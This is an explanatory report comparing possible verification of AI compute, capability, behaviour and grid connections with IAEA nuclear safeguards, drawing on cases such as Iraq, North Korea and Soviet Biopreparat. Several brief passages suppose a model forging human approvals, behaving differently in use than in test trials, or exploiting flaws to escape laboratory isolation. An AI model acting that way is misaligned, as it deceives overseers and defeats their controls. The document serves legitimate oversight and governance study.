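# Verifying AI Capabilities and Connections: What an International Agency Could Check, Compared with IAEA Safeguards

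## What an agency would have to verify, and what IAEA safeguards are

Since 2023, company heads, UN officials and researchers have proposed an international body (here called "the agency") to check whether states and AI developers keep to agreed limits on AI. Many would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The IAEA calls this work safeguards. No such body exists for AI, so any account of how one would operate is either a proposal or an inference from what other inspectors do.

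Suppose states agreed that no AI model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial software without expert help may control the switching equipment of a national power grid without human approval. An inspector checking compliance would need different kinds of evidence to establish which models are running in the country and on whose machines, whether any of them has that capability, and which can send commands to the grid. The inspector would also have to find out whether a person decides on each proposed command with enough time and information to refuse it, or whether a tired operator clicks through hundreds of requests an hour. The operator may also behave differently during the week of the inspection.

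Verification means gathering and weighing evidence on whether a party follows an agreed rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it more loosely, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, which also covers claims that a developer makes voluntarily. Under a treaty, verification normally starts with a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it has and does. Nuclear inspectors check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what the party declared is true, and complete, meaning that the party declared everything it should have.

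Suppose the power grid operator declares two models, both below X, and states that neither can act without an engineer's signature. Inspectors can confirm that the declaration is correct by testing the two models, reading the logs and interviewing the engineers, but these checks might not reveal a third model that a contractor installed last spring. To check that the declaration is complete, inspectors have to look for anything it omits, using indirect signs such as electricity use, chip purchases or an employee's report. This is especially difficult with AI because model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied like any file.

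### Compute, capability, behaviour and coupling

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It is the easiest of the four to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that large-scale AI development needs big data centres that use a lot of power, that inspectors can measure what the chips do, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board says inspectors could verify, now or soon, how much compute there is, where it is, and how it is divided between training and use.

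A rule about capability uses training compute as a proxy. Regulating systems by what they can do would be more direct, but as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers and governments often learn this only after training, or even after release. Governments therefore set thresholds in training compute and look harder at anything above them. The emerging standard when Belfield wrote was 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This method assumes that more compute reliably means more ability, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for it. For the grid rule, compute is a rough proxy at best, since giving a finished model better tools may push it past X without any further training.

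Capability is what an AI system can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to perform. That effort, called elicitation, consists of the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The definition matters because a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough.

Behaviour is what a system tends to do in given circumstances, as distinct from what it can do. The Scientific Advisory Board calls these tendencies "propensities". Two models may be equally able to forge an engineer's approval, even if only one of them would ever do it. The board judges that methods for interpreting the inner workings of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are not yet good enough to verify those workings to another party. An inspector would therefore have to tell the two models apart from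 outside, using tests and records of use.

The board's list of what is checkable now or in the near future includes capability and behaviour through one item, compliance with safety evaluation and mitigation protocols. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran the agreed test on the agreed model. This is useful, but it does not show that the model lacks the ability being tested.

Coupling means the connections through which an AI system's outputs take effect, and how little stands between output and effect. A model that prints advice for an engineer has loose coupling to the grid; a model whose output trips a circuit breaker within a second has tight coupling. The word is not a settled term in the literature on AI, where writers speak more often of affordances, permissions, deployment context or integration. These overlap with coupling without matching it exactly:

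- Affordances are the means of acting that a system's surroundings offer it. On the grid, one affordance would be a network interface that accepts breaker commands. This is the "connections" half of coupling.
- Permissions are the authority to use those means, for instance an account that can send a command with no second signature. They bear on how little stands between output and effect.
- Deployment context is the setting in which people use the system. It identifies what lies at the far end of the connection, a control room or a classroom. The Scientific Advisory Board has this in mind when it lists checks on whether a system is in use in a particular industry, such as health care, finance or the military.
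- Integration is the loosest of these words. It can cover all of the above and also dependence, meaning whether the operators could still run the grid if the model stopped. Coupling, as defined above, leaves dependence out.

Why an agency would need to know both capability and coupling becomes plain if one sets them against each other.

| | No connection to the grid | Direct control of the grid, no operator in between |
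|---|---|---|
| Weak model (below X) | A homework chatbot on a laptop | A simple forecasting model that opens and closes breakers |
| Strong model (above X) | A frontier model in a sealed test laboratory | The same frontier model dispatching power by itself |

The rule forbids only the bottom right-hand case. An inspector needs both test scores and the wiring diagram to identify it, because the same model in the sealed laboratory earns the same scores, and the forecasting model sits at the same point in the network. The rule permits the forecasting model, even though it could black out a city by misreading a sensor. Addressing that risk would require another rule that applies to anything that controls the grid, however capable it is.

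The two facts are also related. A model above X is by definition good at finding flaws in industrial software, and it may also be good at finding them in the software that isolates the laboratory. The stronger the model, the more evidence an inspector should want before accepting that it is isolated.

### What the IAEA does

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and was established in 1957, when its Statute entered into force. According to Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, its job is to promote nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as possible that nobody uses it for military purposes. Under the Statute, inspectors could visit a country's reactors only if the state had agreed to inspections, often as a condition of buying fuel or equipment.

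The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, made safeguards a general obligation. Under the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded nuclear weapons before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

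A non-nuclear-weapon state meets this obligation by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which places all of the state's nuclear material under safeguards. The state keeps accounts of the material, declares it and reports changes. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and sample on site, using a calculation called the material balance, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The aim is to detect in good time the diversion of a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb. Because the standard agreement covers diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", the IAEA does not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone intended one. It is already a serious matter if enough plutonium is missing and the state cannot explain where it went. An AI agency could not apply this reasoning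 to models, because copying a model leaves the original in place and nothing would be missing.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it had declared. Earlier inspections had mainly checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, and inspectors had few means of finding out whether they were complete. The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol, which states adopt voluntarily on top of the comprehensive agreement. Those that do must also report things such as uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and let inspectors into more places at short notice.

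None of this applies in full to the nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China. They have made voluntary agreements that let the IAEA inspect civilian facilities they choose. The IAEA's strictest checks have therefore always applied to countries that had renounced nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the countries that lead in AI.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the IAEA's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, an average of only a little over two per facility. Afina and Lewis call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They add that it has discovered several cases of non-compliance and has helped to reverse them, except in North Korea. Their praise carries some weight because they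 go on to argue that the model would not work for AI.

### The idea of an "IAEA for AI"

By mid-2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had both proposed an international agency akin to the IAEA. Belfield's 2024 paper sets out a much more detailed version. Its International AI Agency would have two jobs, like the IAEA. It would spread access to AI and its benefits, and it would develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. The agency would build on national regulation by checking that each state had a sound regime for the largest training runs. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the NPT, would give states a reason to join, because a state without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips.

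Afina and Lewis reject the analogy mainly on physical grounds. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and routine inspections can detect even tiny traces of these materials. AI is general-purpose software, designed for mass use and increasingly open-source, and they think it is difficult or impossible to contain. They also argued in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They would prefer a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's, which controls which products reach the market, along with an international body that gathers evidence, as the IPCC does for climate change.

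Belfield's paper offers a fair reply to the physical argument. Training a frontier model takes enormous, visible and expensive infrastructure, and the supply chain behind it is narrower than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. But this answers Afina and Lewis only on compute. A trained model is the kind of intangible thing they describe, and an inspector can learn little from the chip supply chain about what the model can do or what someone has connected it to. For the grid rule, Belfield's argument would help establish which models exist but would leave most of the other questions open.

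Andersson Sundén and colleagues take a position between these. They want a treaty organisation with inspectors, but they would not give the IAEA the job. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, chiefly because of how that body involves industry, and add continuous remote monitoring like that of the nuclear test-ban organisation. They also point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This is probably the deepest difference from arms-control inspectors' work, which has mostly been to check whether a banned substance such as sarin is present.

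### Talks between the United States and China

An agency without the United States and China would have little frontier AI to inspect. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held a first session in September within their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

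President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Before the next exchange, due in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

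The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. President Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

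*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that Bessent named a firmer agreement among the trip's major achievements, one to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement has the same form as the grid rule, with armed force as system Y, but it sets no capability threshold. Bessent described it both as humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as "no major military operation" starting without a human being involved. An inspector would need to know which was meant, since the first covers every targeting suggestion and the second perhaps a handful of orders a year. Bessent described no means of checking either.

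If the two governments move on to inspections, past practice suggests they would do the inspecting themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties' own inspectors did the work 95% of the time. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate.

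## Declarations, and what they are worth without inspection

In the IAEA's system, the state files the declarations that inspectors check, even where private companies run the reactors. A national authority gathers the figures from each facility and sends them to the agency. The state's initial report lists all the nuclear material in the country and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the safeguards agreement takes effect. The state then reports changes in the material roughly monthly and sends design information on new facilities. States with an Additional Protocol update the extra information it requires every year, and some states also report their nuclear trade under a Voluntary Reporting Scheme. IAEA staff keep the details confidential, so other governments do not normally see them.

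No single party knows everything that an AI declaration would need to contain. The developer knows how it trained a model, the owner of the data centre knows which chips are in the building, and often only the grid operator knows what it has let the model control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that uses the first two of these parties. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its government or an international body, and the company renting out the computing power would check that notification before letting the run begin. A developer could then hide a run only with its supplier's help. The check is worth much less where one company owns both the chips and the model, as Google does. No one in this scheme would report connections, so the grid rule would need a third filing, from the grid operator.

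Yearly filing would be too slow for models, which developers release and modify throughout the year. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), bases its timetable on the reports that listed companies send to the US financial regulator. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of a material change. ARI proposes this timetable only for reports on the automation of AI research, but it would also suit a list of models and connections.

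Governments will also worry about who reads the filing. The board warns that even the location or capacity of a data centre could reveal other strategic information. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives some reason to think governments could accept this risk. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Test results may be harder to share, since a detailed account of which industrial flaws a model can exploit would help an attacker. An agency would probably need a short public version of the filing and a full version that only its own staff could open.

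### A sample declaration

The invented entries below describe a developer with one large data centre and two models covered by the grid rule. "Paper" means someone at a desk could check the point against other records, such as land registers, utility bills or satellite images. "Visit" means someone has to go to the site or get access to the model. "Not yet" means no current method would settle the point.

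| Line | Sample entry | Is the entry correct? | Is anything missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | One data centre, 150 megawatts | Paper | Paper, for sites this large |
| Chips | 90,000 AI chips, each rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | Visit | Not yet, for small stocks elsewhere |
| Training | One run of 106 days, 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Visit | Visit, for runs at this site |
| Models | Two models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, A and B | Visit | Not yet |
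| Test procedure | Developer ran the agreed cyber test on model A on 14 June | Visit | Visit |
| Test result | Model A solved 3 of 40 tasks | Visit, to repeat the test | Not yet: A might do better with more effort |
| Behaviour | Model A forged no approvals in 2,000 trials | Visit, to repeat the trials | Not yet: A might act differently in use |
| Connections | Model A reads grid data and cannot send commands | Visit, to the grid operator | Not yet |
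| Human approval | An engineer approves every command that model B proposes | Visit, to the grid operator | Not yet |
| Contact | A named officer who answers for the filing | Paper | Paper |

Documents alone are more useful for checking the training line than the table suggests, because a reader can test whether the figures are consistent. Suppose chips in a large run achieve about 40% of their rated speed. Then 90,000 of them perform 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 106 days (about 9.2 million seconds), so the declared figure is plausible. If the developer had declared only 1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 70% of what the site could have done in those months would be unexplained, and the agency would have good reason to ask about it. But a developer who understated the chips and the run in the same proportion would pass this test. The electricity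 bill might reveal the understatement. The board also suggests power meters that detect tampering and report remotely, although a meter cannot show what the chips were computing.

Inspectors need a site visit to check most of the declaration lines that matter for the grid rule, and even a visit does not establish that those lines are complete. An inspector can trace every cable in the control room and still miss a contractor who reaches model A through an ordinary internet account.

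The human approval line is too vague to check, and ARI's blueprint offers better wording. For automated research, it would have developers report what share of the AI's outputs a person examined, and whether the volume and speed of those outputs allow a supervisor to assess each one. A grid operator could report the same information. An inspector could compare it with the control-room logs and would immediately see if an engineer was approving hundreds of commands an hour.

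### Iraq, North Korea and the Soviet Union

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, compared the reactor fuel with Iraq's accounts and found it all present. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, and at Tarmiya they were installing electromagnetic separators to do so. In practice the inspectors went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the ceasefire terms required it to declare everything, but it continued to deny the programme. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the separators, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work the next month.

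The main problem was that Iraq's declaration was incomplete. The fuel Iraq had declared was where it said it was, and every visit that confirmed this made the country look more trustworthy than it was. Even the correct part of the declaration gave limited assurance, because in August 1990 Iraq began a crash effort to turn the declared fuel into a weapon. Baker finds that the comprehensive agreements, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case outsiders discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before it had a bomb.

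North Korea's initial declaration was wrong, and inspectors found this out within months. In May 1992 the government declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a hundredth of the IAEA's "significant quantity", and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the dust to laboratories. Plutonium-241 decays into americium at a known rate, and separation removes the americium that has built up in the spent fuel, so the amount present shows how long ago the separation took place. The laboratories found plutonium of several ages, which pointed to at least three operations. The plutonium that North Korea had presented also did not match the waste.

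The samples could show that the declaration was incorrect, but not how much plutonium North Korea had. To find that out, inspectors needed to examine two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed and North Korea had not declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a visit outside the routine programme. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without access to the sites, inspectors could not determine whether the declaration was complete.

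An AI inspector would have few such traces. Dust in a plutonium plant shows what happened there whether or not the operator wants it to, while the records of a finished training run are files on the developer's own computers. The Scientific Advisory Board mentions cryptographic audit trails, which make later changes to such records hard to hide. These would protect records the developer made honestly at the time but would not help with a run it never logged.

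The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no standing inspectorate. Since 1987 members have agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but many send nothing and no one is responsible for checking the reports that are sent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, describes the convention as relying too heavily on self-reporting.

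The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet at about the time the treaty took effect it was building up Biopreparat. This organisation passed for a civilian drug maker and employed tens of thousands of people, many of them working on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four sites in early 1991, where their hosts denied any weapons work. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected to the United States.

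The failure was mainly one of completeness rather than correctness, and it was far larger than Iraq's. Members filed no regular returns for the first twelve years, and the later Soviet returns left out the weapons work. No inspector had a mandate to look for what was missing.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification systems of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 48.82, and START I, a US-Soviet missile treaty, 58.69. The exact figures depend on the researchers' choice of weights, but a gap this wide would probably remain under most other choices. Biological weapons are no less dangerous than the missiles START I covered, and the paper attributes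 the outliers more to the politics of each negotiation than to the danger of the weapon. Washington and Moscow, for example, had equal reason and equal ability to demand rigorous checks of each other.

### What AI developers disclose now

The most familiar AI disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards it added. Developers began publishing these cards voluntarily and still decide most of the contents. Outside testers see only what the developer lets them see. A false statement in a voluntary card carries no special penalty, although general laws against deceiving customers and investors may apply.

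In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models and imposes heavier duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs its safety chapter sends the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. It also reports serious incidents, within two days if they severely disrupt critical infrastructure. The Act itself lets the Commission demand information and test a model, if necessary with access to its source code. From August 2026 the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied in reply to a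 formal request, even if the developer was only negligent.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Large developers that break this rule face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California has no inspectors to check compliance, but the law protects safety employees who report a serious danger.

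New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares such state laws in *Toward a Federal Framework* and observes that the bills that became law were modest and mirror existing industry practice. The more demanding versions failed. Disclosure laws may therefore pass partly because they require little that the leading companies were not already publishing.

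Congress has several proposals but no statute. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would take over many of the state provisions and bar states for three years from regulating AI model development specifically (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced H.R. 9925 in July, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

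The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, comes closest of these to a declaration that someone checks. Large developers would register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework, report on each new model, and send a summary of risks from internal use every three months. They could redact what they publish but would have to give the department a full copy. Each year they would hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own framework. The very largest would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework is good enough. Both the auditor and the verifier would get access to records, staff and systems, and the verifier would have to report any material limits the developer put on its access.

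The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than the rest of the bill. It covers the report on each model, in which a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The fine for false information in the registration is $10,000 a day. A developer counts as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day. Such a company would notice the larger fine if it ran for months, but the registration fine would be only about 0.1 per cent of that daily spending.

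Under ARI's blueprint, government examiners, rather than firms that developers hire, would test the models and inspect each developer's safety practices from the start. Private verifiers would join them only once a healthy market exists. ARI gives a good reason for both testing and inspecting: tests can reveal that a developer did not respond when its model crossed a threshold, and inspections can reveal that nobody ran the tests. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false filings, though the blueprint does not set the amount, and would be protected if they corrected an honest mistake.

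The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes a bill that would provide for safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could set stricter rules. The sponsors were still taking advice on the legal text, so the penalty for a false statement is not settled.

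| | Who can test what the developer files | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary system cards | Testers the developer invites | None specific |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's law | No state inspector | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Hired auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for registration data |
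| ARI blueprint (proposal) | Government examiners | Amount left open |

These rules cover the middle of the sample declaration much better than the top or the bottom. The FRONTIER Act's registration statement lists company names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not data centres or chips. Its report on each model includes the intended use but not the systems that customers have connected to the model. European documentation comes a little closer, because it describes the kinds of system into which a customer could integrate the model. An inspector could not learn from any of these filings that a particular model can open breakers on a particular grid.

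The bill does contain one useful provision, which would require a developer to submit a new report after a "substantial modification". This can include adding a feature that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A feature that lets a model send commands to industrial equipment might well qualify, but the same link built by a customer without the developer's help probably would not.

### The case for declarations alone

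There is a reasonable case for a reporting-only agreement. A declaration sets a definite baseline against which later evidence can be compared. It also creates liability, because a company that has signed a false statement is easier to punish than one that kept quiet. And it helps whistleblowers, who can point to a particular line and say that it is untrue. Supporters can also argue that a modest agreement is better than a strict one that governments won't sign. Wan and colleagues think that reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events could carry over to AI, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to put in place and to justify.

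North Korea is the best evidence for the baseline argument. Its government had declared one separation, so when inspectors found traces of three, they knew it had lied. Without the declaration, the traces would have shown only that the plant had been operating. But inspectors had to take swipe samples inside the building to find those traces. Nobody in Vienna could have known from the initial report alone that the declared figure of 90 grams was wrong.

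In Iraq the declared baseline did some harm, because inspectors used it to decide where to look and spent a decade confirming the innocent part of the country's nuclear work. An AI agency could easily make the same mistake by retesting the declared models every quarter while the model that matters runs somewhere else. The remedy is to direct part of the effort at undeclared sites and models, which requires a right of access to them.

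Liability works much better against companies than against governments. A prosecutor in California can take a developer to court, demand its emails and win a fine. No one could do this to the Soviet Union, because complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet government had a veto. Iraq faced consequences, but only after it had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Under an AI treaty, states would make the declarations, but the threat of a lawsuit would apply to companies.

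Even for companies, liability does not fully cover declarations about capability. The FRONTIER Act punishes statements that a developer knows to be inaccurate, but the entry "3 of 40 tasks" is accurate even if the developer ran the test with poor tools and little computing time. A company can therefore avoid learning how dangerous its model is and still sign in good faith. The European standard is better because it covers negligence, but to prove negligence a regulator would usually have to test the model properly itself, which is a form of inspection.

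The whistleblower argument has precedents, but the disclosures came late. Insiders helped expose both the Iraqi and the Soviet programmes. In Iran, as Wasil and colleagues recount, an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. Pasechnik defected from the Soviet programme fourteen years after the convention took effect, although thousands of people knew about the programme. AI researchers at a private company can resign and talk to a journalist, so a secret there would probably come out sooner. Staff on a classified government project would face a risk closer to Pasechnik's, and many of them would not know what customers had connected to the model.

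A whistleblower's report is also useful only if someone can act on it. After Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments knew a good deal about Biopreparat, but they still needed more than a year of private diplomacy to arrange four visits, and their hosts lied to the visitors. ARI's blueprint addresses this problem within one country by letting an employee's disclosure trigger an examination of the developer. An international agreement without inspection rights would have no equivalent mechanism.

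Reporting alone can therefore be at most a first stage. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system whose legal powers allow states to close the gaps quickly when they want to. Those legal powers are easy to neglect. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol with inspections in 1995, twenty years after the treaty took effect. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect its companies' trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

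## Keeping accounts of nuclear material and of AI chips

Nuclear inspectors test a declaration much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They divide each plant into material balance areas. An area may be a single workshop or a whole reactor building, as long as the operator can measure all the material that enters it, leaves it and is inside it on a given day. The operator keeps a ledger for each area and takes stock of all the material there, usually once a year.

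Comparing the ledger with the stocktake gives a figure that the IAEA, in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), calls material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a workshop begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 590 kg left at the end. According to the ledger, 600 kg should be there, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. How worrying that is depends on the form of the material. Inspectors can count fuel rods, so the MUF in a store of them should be zero, and any other figure points to a bookkeeping mistake or a missing rod. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, handles liquids and powders. Some of the plutonium sticks to the pipes, some leaves with the waste, and every scale and laboratory instrument is slightly off. Inspectors there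 expect a nonzero MUF and have to judge whether it is too large for measurement error to explain.

### How much plutonium can go missing

The IAEA measures a loss against the significant quantity, which is larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction because it allows for material wasted in making a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the corresponding deadlines for detection.

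| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

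The IAEA may extend these deadlines in countries with an Additional Protocol where it has found no sign of undeclared activities. Even the one-month deadline is rather long, since a state that had everything else ready could make bomb parts from plutonium metal in about a week.

The IAEA expects a measurement error of 1% at plutonium reprocessing plants. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the yearly MUF would then have a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have to ignore any MUF below 1.645 standard errors, about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the MUF as to enlarge it. To set it off 95% of the time, the loss would have to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, about 263 kg in all, or 33 significant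 quantities. An operator who took one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an operator who took nothing.

The IAEA's glossary suggests an even lower rate of false alarms, typically 1%, which would raise the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 320 kg. Lyman, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, reports that Marvin Miller of MIT made a similar calculation in 1990. Miller arrived at 246 kg for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan.

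Taking stock every month would reduce the detectable loss to about 22 kg, because the plant handles about 667 kg in a month and the standard error would fall to 6.7 kg. This would make a sudden theft much easier to detect, but it would help less with a gradual one. An operator can take a little each month, and an instrument that always reads slightly high will hide some of the loss every time. Some plants also keep what the IAEA calls near-real-time accounts, which estimate the material in each tank without stopping work.

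Discrepancies have sometimes taken years to explain. At a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, plutonium powder built up inside the sealed boxes where the operator made fuel, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open. According to Lyman, the operator agreed to shut the plant and recover the powder only after an outside group had made the gap public. It then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in late 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in England, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The plant's operator and European inspectors had earlier described its near-real-time accounts as "fully operational". The accountants did notice the problem before the safety staff.

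Because accounting is this unreliable at large plants, inspectors also use seals and cameras. A seal is a loop of wire or optical fibre threaded through the lid of a container or the door of a store, and opening it leaves a mark. Electronic seals also record each opening. If the seal is intact and the camera shows nobody moving the container, inspectors can trust their last measurement without repeating it. If the seal is broken, they measure the material again, because a broken seal does not prove theft.

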